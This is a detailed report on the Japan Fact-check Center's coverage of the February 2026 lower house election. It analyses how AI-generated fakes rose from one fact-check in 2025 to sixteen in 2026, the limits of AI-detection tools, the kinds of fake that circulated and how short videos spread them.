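# The Japan Fact-check Center and AI-generated fakes in the February 2026 lower house election

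## The fact-checkers and the election

The Japan Fact-check Center (JFC) is a non-profit newsroom that checks claims circulating on the Japanese internet and publishes its verdicts. The Safer Internet Association, a group of Japanese internet companies, founded it in October 2022. In early 2026 the JFC covered a general election that the prime minister had announced less than three weeks before polling day. Its editor-in-chief, Daisuke Furuta, counted far more fact-checks of suspected fakes made with artificial intelligence (AI) in that campaign than in the July 2025 national election.

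### Terms

Misinformation is any false information, including disinformation, which is spread on purpose to deceive. Someone who doctors a clip to fool voters is producing disinformation, while a voter who forwards it in good faith is passing on misinformation.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real. A lot of false election material involves no AI, since an invented quotation or an old photograph with a new caption can mislead people just as well.

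A fact-check is an article that tests one circulating claim against evidence and gives a verdict. Each one shows the claim and the steps of the check, with links to the evidence so that readers can repeat the work, according to *ファクトチェック*, the page where the Japan Fact-check Center collects them. Fact-checkers do not test opinions. *JFC活動報告 「情報インテグリティのために」* (2025), an activity report from the center, gives the example of a person who sees clouds, expects rain and decides to take an umbrella. A fact-checker can test only whether there are clouds. The possible verdicts are accurate, almost accurate, baseless, inaccurate and false. "Baseless" covers claims with too little evidence to test, and "inaccurate" covers claims that are partly right but wrong or misleading on something important.

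One fact-check on the Japan Fact-check Center's front page concerns the August 2026 Kagawa governor's race. A post on X with more than 220,000 views treated a broadcaster's early call of the winner as a sign of fraud. The center rated the claim false because news organisations base such calls on reporting before the vote and on surveys of voters.

An explainer describes a pattern across many claims without giving a verdict on any one of them. Some explainers are for prebunking, which means warning people about common false claims and tricks before they see them.

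### Where the center came from and who pays for it

Joint fact-checking of Japanese elections began with the lower house election of October 2017. Reporters from 19 newspapers, broadcasters and online outlets worked on one project, and four online outlets ran another with FactCheck Initiative Japan (FIJ), a non-profit that promotes fact-checking. FIJ regards the two projects as the start of full-scale fact-checking in Japan.

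The center grew out of government policy. In February 2020 a study group at the communications ministry recommended that private bodies deal with false information online, rather than new laws. The Safer Internet Association convened a forum of experts that June. After ten meetings, according to the association's account at the launch, the forum called for more teaching of media literacy and for a new fact-checking organisation. The forum wanted the organisation to examine claims that stir up panic after disasters and crimes, cause serious economic damage, threaten democracy or deepen social divisions. Furuta now wants platforms to have legal duties, which goes well beyond the policy that led to the creation of his newsroom.

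According to the Japan Fact-check Center's *Structure of JFC*, the association's members include the electronics company NEC, the online marketplace Mercari, and LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo! Japan and the messaging service LINE.

The Japan Fact-check Center depends on grants because it makes its articles free to read, reasoning that corrections behind a paywall cannot compete with false claims that are free. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave 1.5 million dollars at the start, and Yahoo Japan gave 20 million yen. In late 2023, LY Corporation added 5 million yen and Meta added 4 million. Google.org supplied about 86 percent of the center's income over the first two fiscal years. The center's reported income has fallen each year since the launch, from 124 million yen in the six months to March 2023 to 83 million in the next fiscal year and 50 million in the one after. In that last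 year it spent 62 million yen and covered the gap from earlier grants.

The center warns that it might have to stop work within months if a single platform withdrew its support. Seoul National University's fact-checking center suspended operations after losing such support. The Japanese center's accounts suggest it could last somewhat longer. If the sums carried forward each year can simply be added together, it had about 89 million yen in hand at the end of March 2025, more than a year's spending. But its income was still falling, and money is short across the field. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), 76 percent of the 141 organisations surveyed, from 71 countries, described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

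### Independence, staff and output

The center takes money from Google and Meta, which own YouTube and Instagram, where some of the material it checks appears. Its rules are meant to keep that money from influencing editorial decisions. The editors alone decide what to check, how to check it and what to publish. A steering committee, made up mainly of academics and chaired by the Kyoto University law professor Masahiro Sogabe, evaluates their work and can recommend that the board of directors dismiss the editor-in-chief. An audit committee of two lawyers and a law professor oversees the steering committee and looks for conflicts of interest with sponsors. The center also keeps its money in a separate account from the association's.

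The center is not fully separate from the association, whose executive director, Susumu Yoshida, is also the center's secretary-general and whose staff help with research. The committees review articles only after publication, which protects the editors from interference but means that neither committee can stop a bad fact-check before readers see it. When the center started, its remit excluded articles in general newspapers, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese fact-checking body for social media aims to counter fake news*.

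The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute in the United States, provides some outside scrutiny of the Japan Fact-check Center. The network certifies fact-checkers against five principles. The center joined in May 2023, according to its slide presentation *日本ファクトチェックセンター 活動実績と今後の施策*. Anyone who thinks the center has broken the network's rules can complain to the network.

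Furuta has been the center's editor-in-chief since September 2022, a month before it opened. He joined the Asahi Shimbun, a national daily, in 2002, reported from Bangkok, headed its Singapore bureau and moved to its digital desk in 2013. In October 2015 he became founding editor of BuzzFeed Japan. He began working independently in 2019, and from September 2020 to August 2022 he was a teaching fellow at Google News Lab, where he trained more than 20,000 journalists and students in digital reporting.

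The Japan Fact-check Center had only two full-time employees in early 2025. Its editors now include Ayako Nezu, a former director at the public broadcaster NHK who later qualified as a psychologist, and Kamome Fujimori, a former investigative reporter at the Asahi. Paid student interns help choose and check claims. The center published about 10 articles a month at its launch and between 30 and 40 a month by December 2024. Output has since passed 40 a month, including videos, according to Furuta's slide presentation on fact-checking in practice, *ファクトチェックの実践と課題*.

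The most common complaint the center receives is that it is biased. Furuta responded with figures in the 2025 activity report. Of more than 600 fact-checks up to February 2025, 151 concerned politics, and by far the largest group of these rejected false claims about politicians of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Many critics assume that Furuta, as a former Asahi journalist, must be against the LDP, while others cite the same fact-checks to call the center the party's lapdog. The figures disprove the accusation that the center only defends the opposition, but they cannot show that it chooses claims fairly, because nobody knows how many false claims about each party it could have checked.

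### The election of 8 February 2026

Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 as leader of the LDP, the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the postwar period. The party's long-time partner Komeito had left the coalition, so Takaichi brought in the Japan Innovation Party. On the eve of the election, the two parties held 232 of the 465 seats in the lower house, one short of a majority. Polls put approval of her cabinet at around 70 percent, but support for the LDP at around 30. CSIS's *Takaichi Dominates Japan’s Lower House Election*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the early vote as a gamble on her popularity.

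News of a possible dissolution broke late on 9 January 2026. Takaichi confirmed the plan on 19 January and dissolved the house on 23 January. Official campaigning began on 27 January, and people voted on 8 February. The 16 days from dissolution to vote were the fewest since the war, one fewer than in 2021, according to *ボーターズ* (2026), the magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会, a foundation that encourages people to vote. Takaichi asked voters to decide whether she should stay in office and promised to resign if she lost. Masamitsu Takahashi, a commentator at the news agency Jiji Press, wrote in the magazine that this made the election like a confidence vote in one person.

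In January, just before the election, lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party, until then the largest opposition party, joined with those of Komeito to form the Centrist Reform Alliance. The new party entered the campaign with 167 seats and won 49.

| Party | Seats before | Seats won |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party | 198 | 316 |
| Centrist Reform Alliance | 167 | 49 |
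| Japan Innovation Party | 34 | 36 |
| Democratic Party for the People | 27 | 28 |
| Sanseito | 2 | 15 |
| Team Mirai | 0 | 11 |

The LDP became the first single party since the war to win two-thirds of the lower house, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ruling LDP Claims Historic Win in Lower House Election* (2026). Most counts give it 316 seats, but The Star's *Japan election results confirm super-majority for Takaichi's party* (2026) reports 315, based on interior ministry data. The swing in votes was smaller than the swing in seats. The LDP took 36.7 percent of the proportional vote, about two points more than in 2021, and Takahashi attributes part of the landslide to opposition candidates who split the vote in single-seat districts.

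### Why sixteen days is too short

Anyone can make up a false claim in a moment, but checking it takes time, and few people in Japan do that work. Video adds to the work. Furuta says fact-checkers have established ways of testing the evidence and logic in a written post, but with short videos they first have to turn a huge number of clips into text and pick out the doubtful ones.

Newsrooms had less time to prepare for the February 2026 election than for the upper house election of July 2025. Upper house elections take place every three years, so newsrooms can plan for them, but in 2026 they had 30 days between the first reports of a dissolution and the vote. FIJ met with newsrooms before the 2025 campaign opened and supplied them with transcripts of party leaders' debates and speeches. Its shared page of links to fact-checks listed 214 articles by the day before that vote, the earliest from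 23 May, and 114 of them came out in the final week, according to FIJ (2026). In its *2025年度 事業報告書*, the report for the year to March 2026, FIJ acknowledged that it had lost moderators and office staff and had trouble keeping its listing of fact-checks up to date.

Early ballots made up 46.5 percent of all votes cast, up from 37.5 percent at the previous lower house election, and in 25 of the 47 prefectures about half of voters or more voted early. A fact-check published on the last weekend came too late for these early voters. If the fact-checks were concentrated in the final week again, as they had been in July, many of them appeared after much of the electorate had already voted.

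Morihiro Ogasawara, a Toyo University professor who surveyed voters straight after the election, said in Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) that the volume of false information seemed to outpace the capacity of television and other news media. Furuta expects worse in 2027, when Japan holds local elections across the country at once and campaigns are even shorter than those for national elections.

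The center published 25 fact-checks and six explainers on the February election. Japan's other fact-checking organisations and major media together published 71 fact-checks.

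## How far AI fakes increased between the 2025 and 2026 elections

Those two figures, from Furuta's slides, add up to 96 fact-checks. Furuta gives the same total in the June 2026 issue of 明るい選挙推進協会's magazine, and reports that 16 concerned suspected AI material. He reports only one such fact-check for the upper house election of July 2025.

The center did the count itself, including its own work and that of newspapers and broadcasters across the country but excluding the explainers.

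Sixteen of the 96 fact-checks, or about 17 percent, involved suspected AI material. Most of the false claims that newsrooms chose to check in this campaign were still of older kinds. The center's own checks also dealt with false information about candidates and parties, unsupported claims of election fraud and statements by the candidates themselves.

### Measured against the 2025 total

Furuta's article mentions one AI fact-check from 2025 but gives no total for that year, so the share can't be calculated from the article alone. The nearest available total is the 214 articles on FIJ's shared page. If one of those concerned AI, the share was about half a percent.

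The two totals are not closely comparable. FIJ counted what it calls verification articles as well as fact-checks, and it started on 23 May, about six weeks before the official campaign opened. Furuta's figure covers only the campaign. However, newsrooms that follow FIJ's own guidelines published 47 of the listed articles in the last week before the 2025 vote. Even if those 47 were the only fact-checks of the whole campaign, one AI fact-check would be only 2 percent of them.

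| | Upper house, July 2025 | Lower house, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official campaign, to the eve of the vote | 17 days (3–19 July) | 12 days (27 January–7 February) |
| Fact-checks | 214 from 23 May, of which 114 in the final week (FIJ's count) | 96 (the center's count) |
| Fact-checks of suspected AI material (the center's count) | 1 | 16 |
| AI share | about 0.5 percent of 214 | about 17 percent |

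The campaign of 2026 was also five days shorter, so newsrooms published the 16 in less time than they had in 2025.

A general growth in fact-checking cannot explain the rise, because total output appears to have fallen. This is despite the fact that more newsrooms may have been checking claims in 2026, after nine joined FIJ's network during 2025 and brought the number to 21. The 96 fact-checks of 2026 average eight a day, compared with about 16 a day on FIJ's list in the final week of the 2025 campaign. July 2025 was unusually busy, with 208 fact-checks on FIJ's site and no more than 57 in any other month of that year. Television broadcasters had made a special effort for that election, strengthening their fact-checking after a 2024 governor's race in which more voters had relied on social media and video sites than on television (Uesugi and Akimoto, 2025, *Changes in TV Election Coverage*).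 FIJ's listing is not up to date, so there is no comparable total for February 2026 to confirm whether output fell.

If AI material had made up the same share of fact-checks in both elections, about five of the 17 AI fact-checks would have come from February 2026, but 16 did. It is safer to say that newsrooms went from almost never checking suspected AI material to checking it more than once a day than to call this a sixteenfold increase. Only one AI fact-check came from 2025, and two more that year would have cut the multiple to about five.

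### Articles are not fakes

A count of articles is a poor guide to how many fakes existed or how many people saw them. Two newsrooms can check the same clip, and a single article can cover many claims, as did one the center published on 5 February about party leaders' statements in a debate. In June, after someone outside the center raised a problem, the editors found that the article contained statements that nobody makes in the debate video. They had used AI to extract the points at issue and had not checked all of the results. The center deleted the passages, apologised, and in November published a report with a plan to prevent a repeat. The article did not concern an AI fake, so the count of 16 is unaffected.

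The count also gives every fake the same weight, regardless of how many people saw it. A YouTube channel of AI-made grandmothers complaining about politics had nearly six million views, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*, which summarises a Japan Times report. A fact-check of that channel would add one to the total, the same as a fact-check of a picture seen by a few hundred people.

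Newsrooms also choose what to check based on what they notice and think important, and by early 2026 many editors may have been looking out for AI. FIJ's transcripts in 2025 were suited to fact-checking what politicians said, not videos. If editors moved their attention from speeches to clips, the number of AI fact-checks would rise even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

This probably explains some of the increase, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because newsrooms would have had to pass over a dozen or more AI fakes worth checking in July 2025 while publishing more than 100 articles in the final week alone. Furuta also has an interest in the result, since his newsroom depends on grants and he uses the rise to argue for new rules. But he gives the counts for both elections along with the total for 2026, so others can redo the work.

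### "Suspected" AI material

Furuta says only that the material in the 16 fact-checks was suspected of being AI-generated. *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか。日本にも参考になる『判定』の問題* (Furuta, 2026), a newsletter he wrote after the American midterm elections of November 2026, explains why it is hard to be certain.

His main example is a photograph that a reporter posted from a Democratic Party gathering in Michigan. Critics noticed that a handbag and a pair of shoes did not match the real products. Someone ran the picture through Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that AI tools from Google and some other companies put into their output. The detector indicated that an OpenAI tool had made or edited the picture. The reporter replied that ChatGPT had only brightened and sharpened it. The result was correct that an OpenAI tool had been used, but it could not show how much the tool had changed,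 because a picture comes up as "edited" whether the tool slightly adjusted the light or invented a person.

SynthID's detector cannot recognise the output of AI tools that do not use its watermark. OpenAI announced only in May 2026 that it would add SynthID to its images, so a fact-checker who tested a ChatGPT picture in February would probably have found nothing. As Furuta puts it, "not detected" does not mean genuine. Other detectors estimate from an image's appearance whether AI made it, and they can also be wrong, for instance on heavily cropped pictures.

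So the 16 could include some material made with very little AI, and some of the other 80 could involve AI that nobody spotted. One false rumour in the campaign was that a real video of the crowd at a Centrist Reform Alliance speech was AI-generated. A newsroom that debunks this rumour has written about AI without finding a fake, and Furuta does not say whether the center counted such articles among the 16.

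### Better fakes, and more of them

Furuta attributes the rise to changes in both the quality and the quantity of deepfakes. He writes that the deepfakes that spread after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and during the war in Gaza from 2023 were easy to recognise because the outline of a face was blurred or the mouth moved unnaturally. In many of the 2026 videos, he can no longer distinguish the lighting, the rhythm of the blinking or the small changes in tone of voice from those in real footage. People without technical knowledge can also now produce convincing videos in large numbers. Some of the election deepfakes attacked parties and candidates, while others supported the prime minister.

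The claim about quantity fits the count well. The claim about quality is harder to test because it rests on an experienced fact-checker's judgement rather than a measurement. He also based it partly on material unrelated to the election, since his article opens with him resigned to being unable to judge whether videos of air strikes on Iran are real.

The two changes also have opposite effects on the count, which rises when there are more fakes to find and falls when better quality makes them harder to find. If deepfakes have become as good as Furuta says, fact-checkers will have missed a larger share of them in 2026 than in 2025, and the count understates the rise. The count also becomes less useful as the tools for making fakes improve.

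Furuta's article came out four months after the vote, but people were talking about a surge before polling day. During the campaign, The Decoder described voters as facing a flood of AI-made fakes. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that AI-made street interviews supporting a candidate had spread widely and that fact-checking organisations were warning users. The entry is dated 3 February, five days before the vote. Neither source gives a count, and the summary in the OECD's entry is itself AI-generated. They do show that a surge was reported before the center added up its articles, and that newsrooms had good reason to look for AI material while choosing what to check. This makes it harder to separate a rise in fakes from a rise in attention.

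Spending on AI-made political advertisements rose sharply in the United States, which offers a rough parallel. Furuta cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising. It found 289 advertisements that campaigns had made or altered with AI for the 2026 midterms, with more than 187 million dollars spent on showing them. For the whole 2024 election cycle, it had found less than 50,000 dollars in such spending. Many of these paid advertisements were not fakes in the sense meant here, but they support the part of Furuta's explanation about the tools, because AI video went from rare to routine in another country within two years.

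### A search through 3.5 million social media items

Two companies, GMO Brand Security (GMOブランドセキュリティ) and NABLAS, tried to measure AI material on social media directly. NABLAS carried out the AI analysis, and GMO Brand Security, which sells protection for brands, domain names and intellectual property, published the results in a white paper, *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026).

From 27 January to 7 February the companies searched X, TikTok and Facebook for 1,391 election keywords, such as the names of parties and candidates, and collected 3,518,661 items. These include reposts and quotations, so a popular clip can appear thousands of times. The data therefore reflects what circulated more closely than the center's count, in which a fact-check of a popular clip counts only once.

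The companies looked for AI material in three ways:

- They searched images and videos for visible watermarks, meaning logos or labels that a viewer can see in the picture.
- They looked for metadata, the hidden information in a file about when, how and with what device someone made it.
- NABLAS used AI to look for signs of generation, for similarities to existing material and for details that did not fit together.

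Metadata was of little use because social media platforms re-encode uploaded files, which often strips it out. The AI analysis could pick up signs of generation, but the companies treated it only as supporting evidence. They concluded that outsiders cannot reliably recognise AI fakes with current technology, and that a visible watermark is the most accurate sign available. Relying on watermarks is a serious weakness in a search for deception, because anyone who wants to fool people can crop out the mark or use a tool that does not add one. Watermarks also do not always come from AI tools, and those the companies found included marks of news media, production companies, platforms and individuals.

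The companies detected no marked increase in posts with AI fakes during the campaign. However, they found that the rate of AI-generated images and videos rose by up to 1.46 times after the campaign opened, and that posts containing them tended to spread more on X and Facebook.

To get the figure of 1.46, the companies took the daily rate of visible watermarks on each platform, found the two dates between which it had grown the most, and divided the later rate by the earlier one. This method gives a number above one for any rate that rises and falls from day to day, even if the rate ends the campaign where it began. The ratio also does not show how common the watermarks were, since a rise from 1 percent to 1.46 percent gives the same result as a rise from 10 percent to 14.6 percent.

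GMO and NABLAS's finding of no marked increase is compatible with Furuta's, because they compared days within one 12-day campaign, while he compared that campaign with one seven months earlier. Both findings would be right if AI fakes had become common by late January and stayed common. The companies collected no data on the July 2025 campaign, so their results can't be used to confirm or refute his comparison.

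The companies say they could not judge quickly and accurately where an item came from, what its maker intended or whether it was true. People also use AI for legitimate purposes, so signs of AI in a post do not show that it is false. Someone has to read the text around a picture and check how it spread, usually after the event. The companies could also miss posts that users had deleted or hidden. GMO Brand Security says in its English summary, *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election*, that the study does not aim to classify disinformation definitively.

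Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, because worry about fakes creates demand for ways to establish where content comes from, which is GMO's business, and for the kind of AI analysis that NABLAS provided. The white paper recommends wider use of official account badges, partly on brand-security grounds. GMO also got publicity by supplying the results to a national news programme five days after the vote, as it announced in GMO Brand Security's *Cooperation with Nippon TV's "news every."* But the reports of seeing no marked increase in fakes and of the available detection methods being unreliable run against the companies' interest, so they deserve more trust than the figure of 1.46.

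The companies did not search YouTube or Instagram, which is a serious gap in the study for this election. Furuta names YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, along with TikTok, as the services that sped up the spread of the fakes. The footage of the grandmothers, which had nearly six million views, was on YouTube, so the companies would have seen it only if someone had copied it to another platform.

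## What the fakes showed and how they spread

Most of the AI fakes that fact-checkers and reporters described during the campaign showed people doing something, such as pensioners cheering the prime minister, opposition leaders dancing or old women complaining about politics. Few depended on a false claim about policy. Some people also dismissed pictures of real crowds as fakes.

### Supporters who do not exist

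The center's explainer on these fakes, which Furuta's slides list by title, mentions AI-generated elderly people wildly cheering Takaichi. These fakes flattered a politician, although deepfakes are better known as a way to attack politicians.

Other fakes imitated street interviews, in which passers-by seemed to tell a reporter whom they supported. The OECD entry on these interviews covers still images as well as videos. Even a real street interview is poor evidence of public opinion, because an editor chooses which answers to show. Viewers may still conclude that ordinary people favour the candidate, and anyone with a video generator can now create that impression without finding any supporters.

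Invented supporters, such as a made-up pensioner, are probably harder to expose than faked politicians. There is no real person to deny what the video shows, and there may be no original footage, which fact-checkers can often find when a video fakes a politician.

The same trick appeared in Britain before the elections of 7 May 2026, when Facebook users shared a video of a presenter asking people in the street how they would vote. Everyone names the party Reform UK except one person, who names Restore. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, concluded that AI had generated the footage and that nobody in it was real.

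Takaichi also had plenty of real fans. Masao Matsumoto, an emeritus professor at Saitama University who heads a survey company, writes in the June magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会 about "Sana-katsu", a nickname for fan activity around Sanae Takaichi. In his company's survey of 3 to 5 February, 34 percent of respondents aged 70 or over intended to vote for the LDP's candidate in their district, the highest share in any age group. The clips of fake pensioners therefore reflected older voters' real support for the prime minister's party. They misled people about who was cheering, but Takaichi was popular, so it is hard to say how much harm they did.

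### The dancing party leaders

Someone used AI to alter a campaign broadcast by the Centrist Reform Alliance so that its co-leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, danced together. The altered version had more than 1.6 million views on X, according to The Star's *Japan election*. The title of the center's explainer also mentions dancing Centrists.

This fake was easier to check than the invented supporters because anyone could compare it with the real broadcast. But a correction does little to undo the ridicule, since someone who learns that Noda and Saito never danced still remembers them looking silly. The party was also only weeks old, so the clip may have been one of the first things some voters saw of its two leaders together.

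The clip's 1.6 million views do not measure how many voters it deceived, because one person can watch a clip several times and many viewers must have taken this one as a joke.

People were altering campaign footage before AI video became common. During the 2024 Tokyo governor's race, a picture spread of Governor Yuriko Koike speaking behind a banner that called her the top graduate of Cairo University. The center found the original Nippon Television footage, in which the banner was plain white. Ayako Nezu retells the case in *選挙で拡散しやすい偽・誤情報の典型パターン* (2026), a prebunking article on false claims that return at every election. Adding words to a banner takes only ordinary image editing, but AI has made it easy to produce fakes that used to take much more skill, such as a convincing video of two politicians dancing.

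### False logos and posters

The Decoder describes a third video, which showed two party leaders with a red, communist-style logo. Viewers could infer that the party was communist without being told so. A party can easily refute a false logo by showing its real one, but it has to repeat the association with communism to deny it.

Someone used a similar method on Genta Koja, a candidate for governor of Okinawa, in August 2026. An image styled as a campaign poster showed Koja's face above a promise to build an Okinawa that serves the national interest. Koja's campaign said it had not made the image, and the center found Google's SynthID watermark in it. The slogan sounds positive but could alienate voters who want a governor to put Okinawa's interests first. Nezu writes that false posters and pictures of speeches now appear in almost every closely watched election.

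### When a fake is a joke

The YouTube channel of AI grandmothers, which has nearly six million views, is closer to entertainment. The women are fictional characters who rant about politics. The center does not fact-check opinions, so it would have nothing to rate unless one of the characters made a false factual claim.

One way to separate satire from deception is to ask whether a clip still works once viewers know that AI made it. A fake street interview does not, because it works only if viewers believe that the people are real voters. The clips of grandmothers complaining and leaders dancing still work, because their humor does not depend on anyone believing they are real.

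But the test applies only to viewers who know the grandmothers aren't real. Others may conclude that old people across Japan are angry about the same things, which is the same false impression that a fake street interview gives. The center also fact-checked the altered picture of Koike, even though it had become an internet meme, according to the fact-check's title. Its explainer on the February election likewise groups the dancing Centrists and the cheering pensioners as fake images and videos. That is a reasonable choice for a newsroom that warns the public, but it means the center's category of AI fakes includes material whose makers may not have wanted to deceive anyone.

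A clip clearly labeled as AI-made does not deceive viewers in the way an unlabeled one can, but people who repost it can cut the label out. In February 2026, makers of campaign clips also had no general legal duty to add a label. In July, parliament passed a law requiring labels on AI-generated images and videos during election campaigns, as The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026) reports.

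### Real crowds that people called fake

Takaichi had asked voters to judge her personally, and people used pictures of crowds to argue about who was popular. Both main camps faced false claims about their crowds. One rumour held that a real video of people listening to a Centrist Reform Alliance street speech was AI-generated. Another held that a genuine photograph of the crowd at a Takaichi speech showed the New Year's Eve countdown in Tokyo's Shibuya district at the end of 2025.

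Only the rumour about the Centrist crowd involved AI. The one about Takaichi's crowd was a much older kind of accusation, that somebody had passed off a picture of one event as another.

The two rumours were among the five confirmed false claims in Ogasawara's survey, which Jiji Press reported ten days after the vote. Nearly 12 percent of the 1,793 respondents had come across the claim about the Centrist crowd, and about 6 percent the one about Takaichi's, according to figures from 明るい選挙推進協会. About two-thirds of those who had seen either claim believed it. Only one of the five claims mentioned AI, and it falsely said that a real video was AI-generated. The survey did not cover the dancing leaders or the invented supporters, so it cannot show whether the fakes or the accusations reached more people.

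The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as an AI fake. Once everyone knows that AI can produce a convincing image of a crowd, people can plausibly deny that a real crowd existed. The Decoder gives the example of Donald Trump, who claimed that authentic photographs of a Kamala Harris rally were AI-made. Such denials become more believable as fakes improve. Furuta admits that he can no longer distinguish many fakes from real footage, which helps explain why ordinary voters would believe such denials.

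Real footage of Trump has also been called fake. In March 2026, a Threads user claimed that the crowd behind him at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, was AI-generated because it did not appear on the phones that people in the audience were holding up. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, explained that the phones were filming at a different angle from the television camera and showed the white wall above Trump. The user had looked for a detail that did not fit, as many people do when they suspect a fake, but real footage contains many such details.

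The Japanese crowd rumours are a mild form of the liar's dividend. In its most worrying form, a politician escapes blame by calling a real recording of wrongdoing a deepfake. The rumours about the two crowds only denied a party credit for the people who had turned up.

In another case, a candidate posted a video of a large crowd at a campaign rally, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly identified it as AI-generated. The Decoder names neither the candidate nor the party, so this may be the same crowd as in the rumour about the Centrist Reform Alliance. If so, Grok's mistake may have started the rumour or lent support to it when it was already spreading.

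A false verdict from a chatbot could be more persuasive than one from a political opponent, because a chatbot has no obvious side in the election. Being able to describe a picture does not make a chatbot reliable at telling whether AI produced it. Komine and Hamada (2026), in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election*, reported five days before the vote that more people were using generative AI to decide whom to vote for, and warned that the answers could be wrong.

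### Why the clips travelled so far

Furuta blames short videos, clips of about a minute or less, for speeding up the spread of the fakes. Users mostly see them through a recommendation system, the software that picks what to show next.

Furuta describes how short clips and recommendation systems help false material spread. A clip of less than a minute leaves out data and context, so it gives the viewer mainly an emotional impression. If it shows something a candidate supposedly did or said, it can stir up feelings before the viewer has had time to check it. The recommendation system then offers more of what the person seems to like. Someone who watches a few favourable clips about a party in a row is shown more of them, which strengthens whatever leaning that person had. Because the system chooses what people see, a maker does not need a large following to reach a large audience.

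Furuta plausibly explains how the platforms work but does not measure how much this changed what voters saw in February. In the GMOブランドセキュリティ study, AI posts spread more widely on X and Facebook, possibly because people like AI clips or because their makers choose subjects that would have spread anyway.

People also spread false claims themselves, in conversation as well as online. In Ogasawara's survey, 6.5 percent of respondents had passed on at least one of the five false claims, or about one in eight of those who had seen any of them. A communications ministry survey, which 明るい選挙推進協会 also cites, asked people more generally why they had spread false information. About 27 percent said they did so because it was surprising, and about 20 percent because it seemed useful to others.

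Money gives people a reason to make clips even if they don't care who wins. Before the upper house election of July 2025, The Japan Times reported that some makers of highlight videos wanted to help a party or candidate, while others wanted the advertising income from views. Most highlight videos are cut from real footage, but someone who generates footage with AI can earn the same income. A maker paid by the view will choose the politician who draws the most viewers, who in early 2026 was Takaichi.

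Furuta says that most people who post these videos are anonymous. Viewers therefore cannot tell whether a clip comes from a fan, someone earning advertising money or someone working for a campaign.

The magazine Shukan Bunshun later reported that Takaichi's camp had asked for videos smearing rival candidates to be made and spread. The allegations cover the LDP leadership race and the lower house election, according to J-CAST News' *高市首相、中傷動画疑惑でも繰り返される「ブーメラン」* (2026). Takaichi at first said that her secretary and the maker of the videos had never met, and later had to correct an answer she had given in parliament. The allegation concerns smear videos in general, whether or not they were made with AI. If it is true, some clips that appeared independent came from people working for a politician.

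### The surge in videos favourable to the LDP

The center also analysed YouTube videos about the election and found that those favourable to the LDP had increased sharply. It attributed the increase to Takaichi's popularity and concluded that short videos were competing on impressions more than on policy. Furuta adds that such clips, which rely on atmosphere more than facts, increasingly create an election's "wind", a Japanese term for a general mood that carries one side to victory.

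The national daily Asahi Shimbun found that about 90,000 election videos appeared on YouTube during the campaign and drew roughly 2.8 billion views, ten times as many as in the 2024 lower house election, according to Financial News' *YouTube Shorts Shook Up Japan's Election* (2026). Videos about Takaichi had about 450 million views, almost twice as many as videos about the LDP. Asia Business Daily's *YouTube Reshapes Japan's Election* takes the figures as evidence of a shift from parties to personalities.

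The LDP also produced popular videos. On 26 January, the day before the official campaign began, it posted a message from Takaichi that passed 100 million views by 4 February. Promotion on X and other platforms probably accounted for some of those views, and some people asked how much the party had spent on advertising, according to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026).

| Material | Reported views | Source |
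|---|---|---|
| All election videos on YouTube | about 2.8 billion | Financial News |
| Videos about Takaichi on YouTube | about 450 million | Financial News |
| Videos about the LDP on YouTube | about 230 million | Financial News |
| Videos about the Centrist Reform Alliance on YouTube | about 140 million | Financial News |
| The LDP's message from Takaichi | over 100 million | Jiji Press |
| The channel of AI grandmothers | nearly 6 million | The Decoder |
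| The dancing party leaders, on X | over 1.6 million | The Star |

The AI fakes with known view counts had small audiences compared with election videos overall. Even if the grandmothers' channel got all its views during the campaign, they would equal about 0.2 percent of the views of election videos on YouTube. The LDP's official message had more than 60 times as many views as the dancing leaders. There were other fakes, and nobody has counted how many of the 90,000 videos contained AI material, so the true share could be much larger. Still, these figures are no evidence that AI fakes made up most of what people watched.

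This limits what fact-checkers could have done about the surge. A flattering clip from a real Takaichi speech may leave out everything a critic would mention, but it is not false, so a newsroom that tests factual claims has little to check. The same is true of a video that only expresses enthusiasm for the prime minister.

It is also hard to know how much the videos helped the LDP. Approval of Takaichi's cabinet was already around 70 percent before the campaign, so the center is probably right that her popularity came first and attracted the people who make clips. The clips could then have made her more popular still. View counts cannot separate the two effects, because a popular politician would attract more views even if the clips changed nobody's mind.

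### The accounts linked to China

Foreign accounts were also active, though against Takaichi. About 400 social media accounts linked to China used generative AI to make and spread false material about her during the campaign, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election* (2026), another entry in its incident database. They combined AI-generated images with coordinated posts.

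The entry does not explain how anyone identified the accounts or connected them to China. This matters because "China-linked" could mean that the Chinese state ran the accounts, that a private company did, or only that they behaved like earlier Chinese networks. The entry's summary is also AI-generated. The figure of 400 is therefore best taken as a report that a campaign existed, and it does not show how many voters saw the posts.

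Other evidence gives this some support. Furuta writes that Nikkei, a business daily, and other media reported a campaign by Chinese accounts against Takaichi, and that the center had itself observed such activity. The center had earlier published an explainer on the false information about Japan and China that multiplied after Takaichi angered the Chinese government with remarks on a possible conflict over Taiwan. Its examples included an altered video that encouraged independence for the Ryukyus, the island chain that includes Okinawa.

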